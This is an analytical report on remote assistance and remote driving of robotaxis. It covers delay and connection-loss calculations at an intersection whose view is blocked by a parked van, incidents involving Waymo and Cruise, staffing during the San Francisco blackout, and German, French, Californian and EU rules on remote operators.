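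T = (D − 44) / 13.9 seconds,

counted from the moment the camera recorded the image. With 100 m of empty lane, that is four seconds, so a five-second answer would come too late. The car can run this check by itself if the approval carries the time of the image. May Mobility says that its system blocks expired commands, though not how soon they expire.

An answer can also arrive after the car no longer needs it. Waymo told Markey that in the "vast majority" of requests, the ADS resolves the problem before an agent answers. This helps traffic flow, but it makes late answers routine, so the car has to discard them properly. Suppose the car behind the van has crept to 25 cm short of the crossing lane when a leftover approval to move half a meter arrives. If the software treated it as a new instruction, the nose would end up 25 cm inside the lane. An approval that names an end point, such as the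 lane's edge, avoids this because the car would go no farther than that point, even if the approval arrived late.

### Steering through a delay

Delay affects a remote driver continuously, because the video arrives late and each command takes time to reach the car. The table compares how far a car travels before it stops for something that appears in front of it, with the ADS driving and with a remote driver. It assumes braking at 5 m/s². The ADS reacts in 0.3 seconds, while the remote driver needs one second plus the 0.3-second round trip to one of Waymo's US centers.

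| Speed | ADS stops within | Remote driver stops within |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s (creeping) | 0.2 m | 0.7 m |
| 2 mph | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| 10 mph | 3.3 m | 7.8 m |

The creeping speed is the important row for the van corner, because the car has to stop there with its nose 45 cm inside the lane to complete its view. If a truck appeared just as the nose reached the lane's edge, the ADS would stop the car with its nose less than 20 cm inside. A remote driver would stop it almost 70 cm inside, where a 2.5 m wide truck driving down the middle of the lane would hit it. At 10 mph, the remote driver would stop the car with its nose beyond the far side of the lane.

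Delay also affects the decision to go. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph (16 km/h), the crossing takes about 3.4 seconds, close to the 3.2 seconds the ADS needs without a limit, so the limit hardly matters. But the remote driver's reaction and the round-trip signal delay add 1.3 seconds. With traffic at 50 km/h, the remote driver would need about 65 m of clear road, compared with 48 m for the ADS, which reacts faster. Turning into the road would be worse, because traffic would keep closing on a car limited to 16 km/h.

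Majstorović and colleagues describe a display meant to compensate for the delay by predicting where the remote vehicle and the moving objects around it will be when a command arrives. It can do this only for road users already in the picture, so a car that comes out from behind the van still appears late.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says that no comparable limit exists for remote assistance. It does not specify whether the 300 milliseconds are for one direction or the round trip. This is a serious gap, because Waymo's US centers would be at half the limit if it applies to one direction and exactly at the limit if it applies to the round trip. Regulators would most need the delay figure for Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that lets its staff steer, but Tesla did not provide one.

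### When the connection drops

All these calculations assume that the signal arrives. Brettin and colleagues argue that no company can guarantee this, because the link depends on cell towers and network traffic outside its control. Extra networks reduce the risk but cannot remove it. The connection becomes critical in the situations where companies most want remote help, because the only backup is then the ADS that has just requested it.

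Stopping is not a reliable way to handle a lost connection. An earlier study by some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line. With a human-driven car following, a rear-end collision was very likely, even when the remote car braked no harder than a person would. The researchers also rejected ordinary driver-assistance functions as a backup, because these need a supervisor and the lost connection leaves the car without one. According to a British guide to remotely operated vehicles, cited by Brettin and colleagues, a straight-line stop is also unlikely to be low-risk in many driving situations.

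At the van corner, the danger comes from crossing traffic. The prototype at Aldenhoven recognized a lost connection after 80 milliseconds. If the link failed one second after a remotely driven car set off from the lane's edge, accelerating at 2 m/s², a car that reacted as quickly as the prototype and braked at 5 m/s² would stop with its nose about 1.6 m inside a lane 3.5 m wide. An approaching driver could not pass it without swerving into the oncoming lane.

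A quick trigger can stop the car unnecessarily. If May Mobility's delay jumped from 140 milliseconds to its worst case of 500, the car would receive nothing for 360 milliseconds. An 80-millisecond trigger would stop the car in the lane as if the connection were lost, although the signal was only late.

Brettin and colleagues propose that a vehicle should accept remote driving or remote assistance only where it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, without any connection. A dedicated onboard system would have the sole job of bringing the vehicle to that condition. They call the permitted conditions a teleoperation operational design domain. Other researchers have instead mapped where the mobile network is good enough for remote driving. Brettin and colleagues think such maps can help keep the service running, but they do not want safety to depend on them.

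In one of their examples, neither the ADS nor the remote system can handle snow, but the remote system can handle rain because the car can still stop safely in rain without help. They would therefore let an operator take over when it starts to rain but not when it snows, with possible exceptions for emergencies, such as a passenger in immediate danger.

At the van corner, the rule depends on whether the car has entered the crossing lane. Before the edge of the lane, the car can stay where it is if the link fails, so an operator may approve movement up to that point. Past the edge, remote operation would be acceptable only if the car could leave the lane without help, by backing up or by completing the crossing. With its nose 45 cm into the lane, the car could back out in about a second at creeping speed if nobody had pulled up behind it. Halfway across, it would have to drive on. A car that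 can do both needs much less help from a person, and Brettin and colleagues concede that a vehicle meeting their condition is in effect already a Level 4 system.

That concession is the main objection to the proposal, and Brettin and colleagues accept it, though it rules out using remote drivers as a cheap substitute for automation that a company has not managed to build. The proposal is still a concept. They leave the design of the emergency maneuver open and report no tests, and one of the four works for Vay, whose business would have to meet the condition. The proposal is comparatively easy to apply at a blocked corner, because the edge of a lane is a fixed line on the car's map, while the limits of rain or snow are hard to detect.

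The companies' answers to Markey fit the rule as long as the car is somewhere the ADS can drive. Waymo says that a car that loses contact can continue to a suitable place and pull over. Aurora's trucks would make a safe maneuver, such as leaving the freeway, if nobody answered a request. Nuro, Motional and Zoox describe similar fallbacks. Any of these would be enough for the car behind the stop line. Tesla checks the connection before a person takes control, but it did not tell Markey what the car does if the link fails while that person is driving.

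## What happens when the human answer is wrong or late

Remote help can fail even when the connection works. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus, asked a remote agent about it, received the wrong answer and drove past the bus. Two years earlier, another Waymo car moved off at a red light on a mistaken remote command. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after it moved without waiting for a reply. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo cars waited at dark traffic signals because replies came late. No parked vehicle hid cross traffic in any of these cases, but they are the clearest public evidence of what can go wrong after a vehicle asks for help.

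### A wrong "No" beside a school bus

The known facts of the Austin case come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, a westbound bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

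The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and so did the driver behind it. There was no crash.

The morning was clear and dry, so weather does not explain the mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because Novi is in the United States, where Waymo's typical delay is a fraction of a second. The stop arms were also still out after the agent answered. The agent may have misread the picture or the question, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. The NTSB has not given a reason, and its findings were still preliminary in September 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo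 robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put the inquiry at 12 to 14 months from January.

Earlier school bus incidents had a different cause. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), a fall 2025 software release changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. While yielding to a school bus, the ADS sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and it drove out of the way. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on November 17.

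The Austin car passed the bus eight weeks after that update. Waymo says the update makes the ADS stay stopped for an active school bus even if it seems to be in the way. Waymo also mentions other school bus improvements, but no change in how the ADS treats a remote answer. If the ADS accepts a remote answer that the signals are off, the update does not keep it stopped.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Part of that period was summer vacation, when few school buses run. NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. The share that began with a wrong remote answer matters because fixing the ADS's own judgment would not prevent those.

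In its defense, Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than people do. It told CBS News that human drivers commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in the Austin district, where its own cars had at least two dozen by January. Five human drivers passed the same bus on January 12, which gives the claim some support. But a fair comparison requires knowing how often each group encountered a stopped bus, and Waymo gave only a nationwide figure of "thousands" of encounters a week for its own cars.

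### A red light, and a car that did not wait

The red-light case is more like the corner with the van because it happened at an intersection with cross traffic. Waymo's account to NHTSA appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. At 10:52 a.m. one day in January 2024, a Waymo car stopped at a San Francisco intersection, then started forward while the light was red. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car. The car did not touch the rider or the moped.

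Koopman blames the remote operator's command and adds that the rider had a green light. He presumes the rider was reacting to the car. If so, the car caused the fall without hitting anyone, and its ability to avoid a collision did not protect the rider.

In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. The car sent a crash alert to the remote center, but its software had misdiagnosed the crash, and it began to pull over without waiting for the center to respond. By Koopman's account, it dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet before it shut itself down. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters analysis.

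Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but it can be dangerous after a collision. Suppose a car edges out past the van and touches a cyclist. Software that detects only that the car's nose is in the lane would back up or drive clear, and either move could injure the cyclist further. The Waymo car in Santa Monica responded better. It stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved to the curb only when a remote agent directed it, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

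In the Cruise case, waiting for an operator would not have been enough by itself. Koopman imagines that the car had waited, but that an operator who hadn't noticed the person underneath had told it to pull over. The result would have been the same, except that a human would have approved it.

### What the vehicle's own check can catch

The companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, which Markey's office doubts because of the Austin incident. That assurance depends on what "dangerous" covers. An ADS can check a suggested move against the objects it detects, even after a wrong answer, but it cannot easily check the answer to a question it sent because its own data were inconclusive.

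*Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) gives an example in which the ADS's check of the operator's answer works well. Scattered cones make it unclear which of two lanes is closed, and the operator replies that the left lane is open. The ADS then checks the left lane for obstacles, and if what its sensors detect conflicts with the answer, it can ask for clarification or stay where it is. A wrong answer here would send the car toward cones or a digger, which its sensors can detect. In Austin, a wrong answer sent the car into an empty lane, where there was no obstacle to detect.

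A little probability shows how much protection the car's own opinion provides. Let a be the probability that the signals are active, as the car estimates it before asking, and let e be the probability that an agent answers wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

a·e / (a·e + (1 − a)·(1 − e)).

| Car's estimate before asking | After "No" from an agent who is wrong 1 time in 100 | After "No" from an agent who is wrong 1 time in 10 |
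|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% |
| 90% | 8% | 50% |
| 99% | 50% | 92% |

A car that was 99% sure the bus's lights were flashing should stay stopped even if a very reliable agent answers "No", but a car that sure would hardly have needed to ask. A car that was only 50% sure should follow the agent's answer. To explain the Austin case, we therefore need to know how sure the car was before it asked (the first column). Either it really was unsure about a bus with flashing lights in daylight, or its software treated the agent's answer as a fact that replaced its own estimate. The software problem would be much easier to fix.

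The formula also assumes that the agent's errors are independent of the software's uncertainty. They may well be related, since the agent and the software rely on the same cameras. If glare hides the lights from the software, it probably hides them from the agent too, and the agent's error rate would then be higher in the cases referred to agents than the average over all cases. A second agent looking at the same images would help less than calculated.

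Waymo's safety chief told the Senate in February 2026 that an agent's information is "just one additional input". Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the accelerator pedal has been one computer input among many for decades, yet nobody doubts that the person pressing it is driving. He is right that knowing an input is one of several tells us little about its influence. In the first row of the table, the agent's input is the deciding one.

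Miller defends remote assistance without assuming that the human check is perfect. A car that couldn't request help would have to stop whenever its software was uncertain or proceed on its best estimate, and Miller thinks both are worse than an imperfect check. That is a good argument for requesting help, but it doesn't justify assuming that the answer is safe.

### A wrong approval at the corner with the van

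A school bus also blocks views. Drivers in the opposite lanes cannot see the sidewalk where students wait or anyone walking behind the bus. The law requires drivers to stop because they may not see a child in time. Waymo notes in its recall report that its sensors kept scanning for people while its cars passed buses and that no collision occurred, but those sensors could not see through the buses.

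Behind the van, as explained earlier, neither the operator nor the car's own check can detect traffic on the hidden stretch of lane.

The companies can still reasonably reply that a car that edges forward slowly and keeps watching can stop when something appears. The table shows whether this works when a vehicle approaches at 50 km/h. The automated car creeps at 0.5 m/s and takes 18 cm to stop, as calculated earlier. The last column is for a truck 2.5 m wide in the middle of its lane.

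| Nose when the truck comes into view | Truck's distance | Time until it arrives | Nose after stopping | Gap to the truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the lane's edge | 20 m | 1.4 s | 18 cm inside | 32 cm |
| 25 cm inside | 28 m | 2.0 s | 43 cm inside | 7 cm |
| 45 cm inside | 44 m | 3.2 s | 63 cm inside | none, 13 cm overlap |

If the truck is already close when it first appears, the car's nose has barely entered the lane and the truck misses it. If the nose is far enough out to be hit, the truck is still 44 m away and its driver has about three seconds to slow down or move over. Wrongly approving one short step is therefore usually survivable, provided the car can stop without a further instruction.

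Cyclists have less room, because the line of sight past the van meets the near side of the lane sooner than the middle. A cyclist riding half a meter from the edge of the lane comes into view only 13 m away when the automated vehicle's nose reaches that edge. At 20 km/h the cyclist has 2.4 seconds, and the handlebars would almost touch the stopped vehicle's nose. A rider can also fall without any contact, as the moped rider in San Francisco did.

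The companies' assurance also fails if the approval covers the whole crossing, because a car that pulls out at normal acceleration may stop in the middle of the lane. It is much more convincing when the approval covers only a 45 cm advance.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Cars at these intersections could still see each other. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars may also ask a remote agent for confirmation, and that so many asked at once that replies were delayed.

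Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger service, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a stop in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

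The 1,593 stops involved only 829 cars, an average of just under two stops each, but several accounts treat each stop as a separate stalled car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

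The delays did harm, though. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others blocked city transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. City dispatchers trying to report stuck cars called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

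In a footnote, SFMTA describes an earlier case, on an evening in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending service stops new trips, but a car waiting at an intersection for an answer still can't leave until it gets one.

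Waymo calls remote help advice, but by its own account some of its cars stayed where they were during the blackout until an agent replied. Those cars depended on the advice to move, even if they were free to reject it once it arrived. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is a fair description of having too few agents to answer the requests, although the rule that made the cars ask was part of their software.

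Lost mobile service is another explanation for the late replies. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that service failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing doesn't mention a loss of contact and attributes the late replies to the volume of requests. Both could have happened in different places, but only a shortage of agents explains why cars that could send a request waited so long.

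### When every vehicle asks at once

Waymo's February 2026 staffing, about 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles, may differ from that on the day of the blackout. At 30 seconds per request, instead of the 20 assumed earlier, an agent answers 120 an hour, and the center's capacity is

70 × 120 / 3,000 = 2.8 requests per vehicle per hour.

The main problem is that requests can arrive together, which the average of one request every 21 minutes does not reflect. That average also counts all 70 people, including the team that handles crashes and police. If all 3,000 vehicles asked at the same moment, the last would get its answer after about 21 minutes. If only the 829 cars in the blackout area asked, the last would wait six minutes, and at least 549 would wait more than two minutes.

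Dark signals produce a steady stream of requests instead of a single burst. Suppose N cars each drive for D seconds between requests, and m agents are free to answer them at 30 seconds apiece. When every agent is busy, the average wait W before an agent picks up a request is

W = 30·N / m − D − 30,

and when this is negative there is hardly any wait. Assume that the other 2,171 vehicles in the fleet each send one request an hour, which keeps 18 agents busy and leaves 52 for San Francisco. With 829 cars there at the same time, W is about 448 − D seconds.

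A car that requests human help every ten minutes gets an answer almost at once. Waits grow only when cars request help more often than about every seven and a half minutes. Below that interval, each minute taken off adds a minute to the wait, so a car that requests help every five minutes waits two and a half minutes each time, and one that requests it every two minutes waits five and a half.

Waymo's account fits this pattern. Signals were dark as early as noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests began to far exceed the usual volume. This was around sunset, which may have made dark signals harder to recognize, though Waymo does not mention it.

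A wait of two and a half minutes at the van corner is a nuisance if the car is behind the stop line. If its nose is already in the lane and the road carries 300 cars an hour, about 12 vehicles will have to get past it before the answer comes. A city bus would have a few centimeters to spare and would probably stop.

A heavy snowfall can also block views at many intersections at once, because plows leave banks of snow at corners across a city. A fleet that normally meets a few blocked corners an hour would then meet them on most blocks, and a remote center staffed for an average day could leave many cars waiting for an answer.

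Overload may also make answers less accurate. An operator with hundreds of cars in the queue has a reason to click quickly, but people need at least several seconds to understand a scene they haven't been watching. Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a remote worker who faces a reprimand if a timer runs out, so they click "proceed" and move on to the next car. Call centers commonly use this kind of time pressure.

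### More staff or fewer questions

Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former NHTSA adviser, concluded that the federal government should regulate remote operations. She told Reuters, in an article carried by Cyprus Mail, that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. In the same article, Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, since they coped badly with a blackout.

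Enough backup staff to cover a whole fleet would be expensive. A center needs 208 agents to answer 829 simultaneous requests within two minutes. If 3,000 vehicles needed help at once, it would need 750 agents, or one for every four cars, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Companies could share a reserve or bring in trained staff from other jobs. Waymo told San Francisco supervisors in March 2026 that it can add agents as demand rises, but KQED reports that its representative could not say how many people it had added for surges.

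The other remedy is for cars to send fewer requests for human confirmation. Waymo describes these requests as a precaution from its early deployment. By the end of January 2026, it had an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests there. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues that less human involvement would make the cars safer. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, and that regulators were at fault for requiring a connection.

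At dark traffic signals, the car should probably ask for help less often, because it can see the cross traffic and a four-way stop is a familiar rule. Asking less would be a poor remedy at a corner with a blocked view, where the car asks because it lacks information. A company could instead let the car turn around or back away after a set time, while it is still behind the line.

The order in which humans answer also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean releasing particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats every vehicle as a separate case. Waymo has since adopted a kind of triage for operational problems, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026).

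KQED reports that a Waymo car later blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, the day before the March hearing. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the city's mayor asked the state in July for standards covering major events and emergencies, after Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. Late replies may not have caused either disruption.

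Legislators have mostly addressed the problem for emergency services. A California law required companies to have a staffed phone line by July 1, 2026, that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. Federal standards proposed that month aim to keep robotaxis out of responders' way (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). A fast phone line would have saved the dispatcher 53 minutes, but it would not by itself shorten the queue the cars were waiting in.

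### What the companies do not disclose

Every calculation here assumes a request rate, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their staff intervene. His office argues that lawmakers need this figure to judge how autonomous the cars are and what risks they pose. It considers Tesla's refusal especially troubling because Tesla's staff can also drive the cars remotely.

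Waymo's published numbers give only an upper limit on how often remote agents answer requests from its cars. The cars drive over four million miles a week, and 70 agents working nonstop at 30 seconds per request could answer about 1.4 million requests a week. That is at most one answered request every 2.8 miles on average. The true rate is presumably far lower, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is ten or a thousand times lower.

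How often the cars request help matters for safety as well as marketing. If Waymo's cars sent one request every 100 miles and agents answered one in a thousand wrong, there would be 40 wrong answers a week. At one request every 1,000 miles, there would be four. The companies have published neither the request rate nor the error rate for this product, so the Austin case could be a rare lapse, or there could be many others that no school bus camera recorded.

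Waymo reasonably objects to one use of such data. It told the CPUC that without an expert's review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed help. Counting every request as a failure would punish a company for building cautious cars. But measuring the time between a request and its answer doesn't require expert review, and neither does counting the answers that an agent or the company later found to be wrong.

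In California, SFMTA wants the number, duration and location of stops on public roads made public so that the city can plan for emergencies, and it asks the CPUC to reject the industry's confidentiality claims. It also proposes that city staff and companies review the data together, which would address Waymo's objection. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at the March hearing to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity.

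Waymo also claimed confidentiality for the blackout figures at a CPUC conference on January 9, 2026, but released them three weeks later. In the filing, Waymo said the release was voluntary and maintained its confidentiality claim for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports.

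## Who may assist or drive remotely, and who is responsible

The law generally sets stricter requirements for a person who steers a vehicle remotely than for one who approves a maneuver. The French, German, Californian and EU provisions on remote operators do not mention approving a car's move past a parked van, so a company or a court has to decide how their general wording applies to that approval.

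### Who may approve a maneuver, and who may steer

French law comes closest to describing remote approval of a maneuver at an intersection with a blocked view. *Automated road transport systems* (2024), non-binding guidance from the French Ministry for Transportation, quotes a 2021 decree under which "remote intervention" includes telling the system to perform, change or interrupt a maneuver, and acknowledging a maneuver it proposes. A decree of August 2, 2022 covers the authorization of people in these remote roles. It distinguishes the operator, who intervenes, from a supervisor, who verifies that the operator follows the procedures.

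Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving assigns remote assistance to a person it calls the "Technical Supervision". According to the Bundesrat's *Drucksache 430/21* (2021), which contains amendments to the act, this person must assess an alternative maneuver and clear the vehicle to perform it. The consultancy Rödl & Partner adds that the person can specify maneuvers or deactivate the vehicle, but that the vehicle plans and carries out all the driving. At a blocked corner, a supervisor who sees 8 m of the crossing lane can make the required assessment for a half-meter advance, but hardly for a whole crossing.

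A separate German ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), covers remote steering and is in force from December 1, 2025 to November 30, 2030. Companies can still use an older exemption procedure until the end of 2026.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced its current rules on April 28, 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A background paper by the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since 2018. The text of the rules is in the DMV's *Order to Adopt*. Its requirements for remote staff apply to vehicles in regular service as well as test vehicles.

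| Rules | Person who approves a maneuver | Person who steers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles | May act remotely if it is safe, but must not drive | Only from within 10 m, with the vehicle in direct sight |
| France | Authorized, with a license for that category of vehicle | Outside the definition of remote intervention |
| Germany | Technical Supervision, with requirements in a separate ordinance | In Germany, aged 21 or over, trained, with an EU, EEA or Swiss license held for three years |
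| California | Any valid driver's license, plus training and certification for each type of request | State permit, license held for three years, clean driving record, training |

California lets companies decide how to sort remote assistance requests into categories. A company could put a request about a corner with a blocked view in the same category as one about a bag on the road, although the first requires a judgment about traffic nobody can see. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported individual permits for both remote assistants and remote drivers, but the adopted rules require them only for remote drivers.

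In 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote operations. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, June 2026) describes new state regulations that require licensing and emergency response plans for automated fleets. The rules followed incidents in which robotaxis blocked first responders, a different problem from a remote operator giving a wrong answer.

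### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

California's rule for remote assistants does not specify which country must have issued their license. This matters most for Waymo, which has remote assistants in the Philippines. Half of its remote assistants work overseas, and they need only a local license. None of the other six companies that Markey questioned has remote assistants abroad. Motional employs a few people without a US license, but only because a physical disability prevents them from getting one.

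Markey's office objects that a foreign license does not replace a US exam, since the rules of the road will almost certainly differ. It also argues that operations abroad may fall under foreign data-protection law, and that distance adds delay. Waymo responds that its assistants only make suggestions, which the ADS can reject, and that network infrastructure matters more than distance. The office replies that Waymo's own figures show a longer delay from abroad. As explained earlier, however, the difference hardly matters for approvals.

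The licensing objection is stronger, though it applies to some requests more than others. An agent deciding whether a car must stop for a school bus needs to know American law, while one looking at the van corner mostly needs to judge distances and speeds on a screen, which ordinary driving tests do not examine in any country. The Austin error does not settle the matter, because that agent worked in Michigan. Error rates for each center, by type of request, would be much better evidence than where a license was issued, but Waymo has not published them.

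### Who is the driver

Under German law, a person who steers a vehicle remotely is its legal driver for as long as they control it or are required to. A remote driver who looks away while the car edges into the intersection is therefore still its legal driver.

Under California's definitions, a vehicle is in "autonomous mode" when the ADS does the driving and in "conventional mode" when a person in the driver's seat does, so remote driving fits neither. A remote driver still seems to meet the definition of "driver", which covers anyone who drives the vehicle or physically controls it outside autonomous mode.

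When a person only approves a maneuver, the automated driving system (ADS) normally remains the driver. Under the French guidance, the ADS remains responsible for carrying out a maneuver that it proposed and a person acknowledged. The same is true when the operator gives an instruction, because the ADS must keep people safe while carrying it out. The EU regulation likewise requires the ADS to keep performing the "dynamic driving task", meaning all the real-time work of driving.

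Yet both the EU and California count maneuver planning as part of the driving task, and the EU lists "gap acceptance", deciding that a gap in traffic is big enough, as one of its functions. An operator who looks at the cross street and decides the car can go is doing this. California defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task in real time, so a strict reader could call this operator a remote driver who needs a permit. I doubt the California DMV intended this. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, it rewrote both definitions to match SAE International's J3016 after companies complained that the draft did not fit industry standards, and J3016 treats this kind of approval as assistance. The problem is smaller if the operator approves only a short advance and the ADS judges the gap.

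Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A car is still autonomous if a remote operator approves a half-meter advance and then disconnects, but it may not be if the operator keeps watching, ready to stop the car, even though that is safer. The Act also provides for licensed operators of vehicles with no responsible person on board. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, and much of the detail depends on further regulations.

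### Who answers for a mistake

In Germany, more than one party can be liable after a crash. A 2026 paper by the Bundestag's research service distinguishes the strict liability of the vehicle's keeper, which does not depend on fault, from the driver's liability for fault. It treats the Technical Supervision as a new liable party, so a supervisor who wrongly released a car into the crossing lane could face a claim without having been its driver. For remote driving, the keeper's insurance must also cover the person who steers.

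Since July 1, 2026, a California police officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by a vehicle in autonomous mode can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. A car that ran a red light on a remote assistant's bad advice would be in autonomous mode, so the notice would go to the manufacturer, not the assistant. If a remote driver had steered the car through the light, the notice would not apply, and the police would presumably have to treat the remote driver like any other driver.

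A 2017 Texas statute also put responsibility on the company side by making the owner of an engaged ADS the vehicle's operator for judging compliance with traffic law. This seems right for the corner where a van blocks the view. The company chooses what the remote operator sees, how long they have to answer and which safety checks an approval switches off, while the remote operator decides little more than whether to approve.

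### Connection and delay

Germany sets a number for remote driving. The time from the camera to the operator's screen, plus the time from the operator's controls to the car's steering and brakes, may not exceed 0.2 seconds in total. Above that, the remote driver has to slow down to

adjusted speed = current speed × 0.2 / actual delay,

so that the car travels no farther during the delay than it would have within the limit. At 0.25 seconds, 50 km/h becomes 40 km/h. With the 0.3-second round trip typical of Waymo's US centers, it would become 33 km/h. Waymo's figure probably leaves out some of what the German rule counts, and Waymo's assistants do not steer, so this only illustrates the scale.

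The formula protects people in front of the car better than it protects a car crossing a road. In 0.2 seconds, a car creeping at 0.5 m/s covers only 10 cm, but cross traffic at 50 km/h covers almost 3 m. Slowing down can even add to the danger. If the delay rises to 0.3 seconds while the car is crossing at 20 km/h with 5 m to go, slowing to the adjusted speed of 13 km/h would keep it in the lane almost half a second longer. Another car would come 6 m closer in that time. The ordinance lets the driver take the traffic into account while slowing down, so a sensible driver would clear the lane first.

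California sets no limit on delay, but a company that wants to run driverless vehicles there must describe its remote operations to the DMV. The description covers the conditions that trigger a request, response times, the data an assistant sees and how that data supports situational awareness. It also gives the average and maximum delay and the tests that showed the system can handle that delay. Aurora and Tesla did not give Markey's office delay figures, but they would have to give them to the DMV before running driverless vehicles in the state.

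The British Standards Institution has published two guides on remote operation, BSI Flex 1886 on the technical system and BSI Flex 1887 on human factors. Companies can follow them voluntarily, and regulators can use them to judge whether a description is adequate. SAE International's J3016 is less useful for this because it defines roles but sets no limits on delay, staffing or training.

### Staffing

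Germany allows a remote driver to drive only one vehicle at a time and requires a sufficient number of drivers, but it does not set a ratio. California asks companies to explain how they decide how many assistants they need. Asking this before the San Francisco blackout would have been useful, although a company could have answered with a plan for an average day.

The only firm response time is the 30-second limit on California's phone line for first responders. SFMTA says the person who answers must have situational awareness of the vehicle and be able to affect its movement, which is hard to do in that time. SFMTA asked the DMV to collect regular data on actual response times and was disappointed that the rules rely on companies' own certification. The limit does not cover the vehicle's own requests, so the law does not require a quick answer even when a car's front end is in the crossing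 lane.

### When the link or the person fails

The German ordinance requires a remotely driven car to detect a lost connection by itself and reach a minimal risk condition without endangering other road users. Read strictly, this rules out any crossing where the car could stop only in the lane. The rule resembles the proposal by Brettin and colleagues, except that the ordinance lets the car use functions below the usual legal threshold for automated driving. The authority that approves the operating area must check the emergency maneuver there under real conditions, so the result of the check depends heavily on which streets the authority picks.

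California requires that a remote assistant be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current travel path and keep it there. At a corner where a van blocks the view, this is the right capability while the car is behind the stop line, but once the car's nose is in the lane, the same command holds it in front of traffic.

According to the French guidance's January 2024 summary, the EU regulation requires approval tests to include scenarios such as the absence of the remote operator. The approval authority must also consider the operator's possible errors and misunderstandings. The vehicle must record its requests and the operator's inputs, which would help investigators determine after a collision whether the operator had approved the move.

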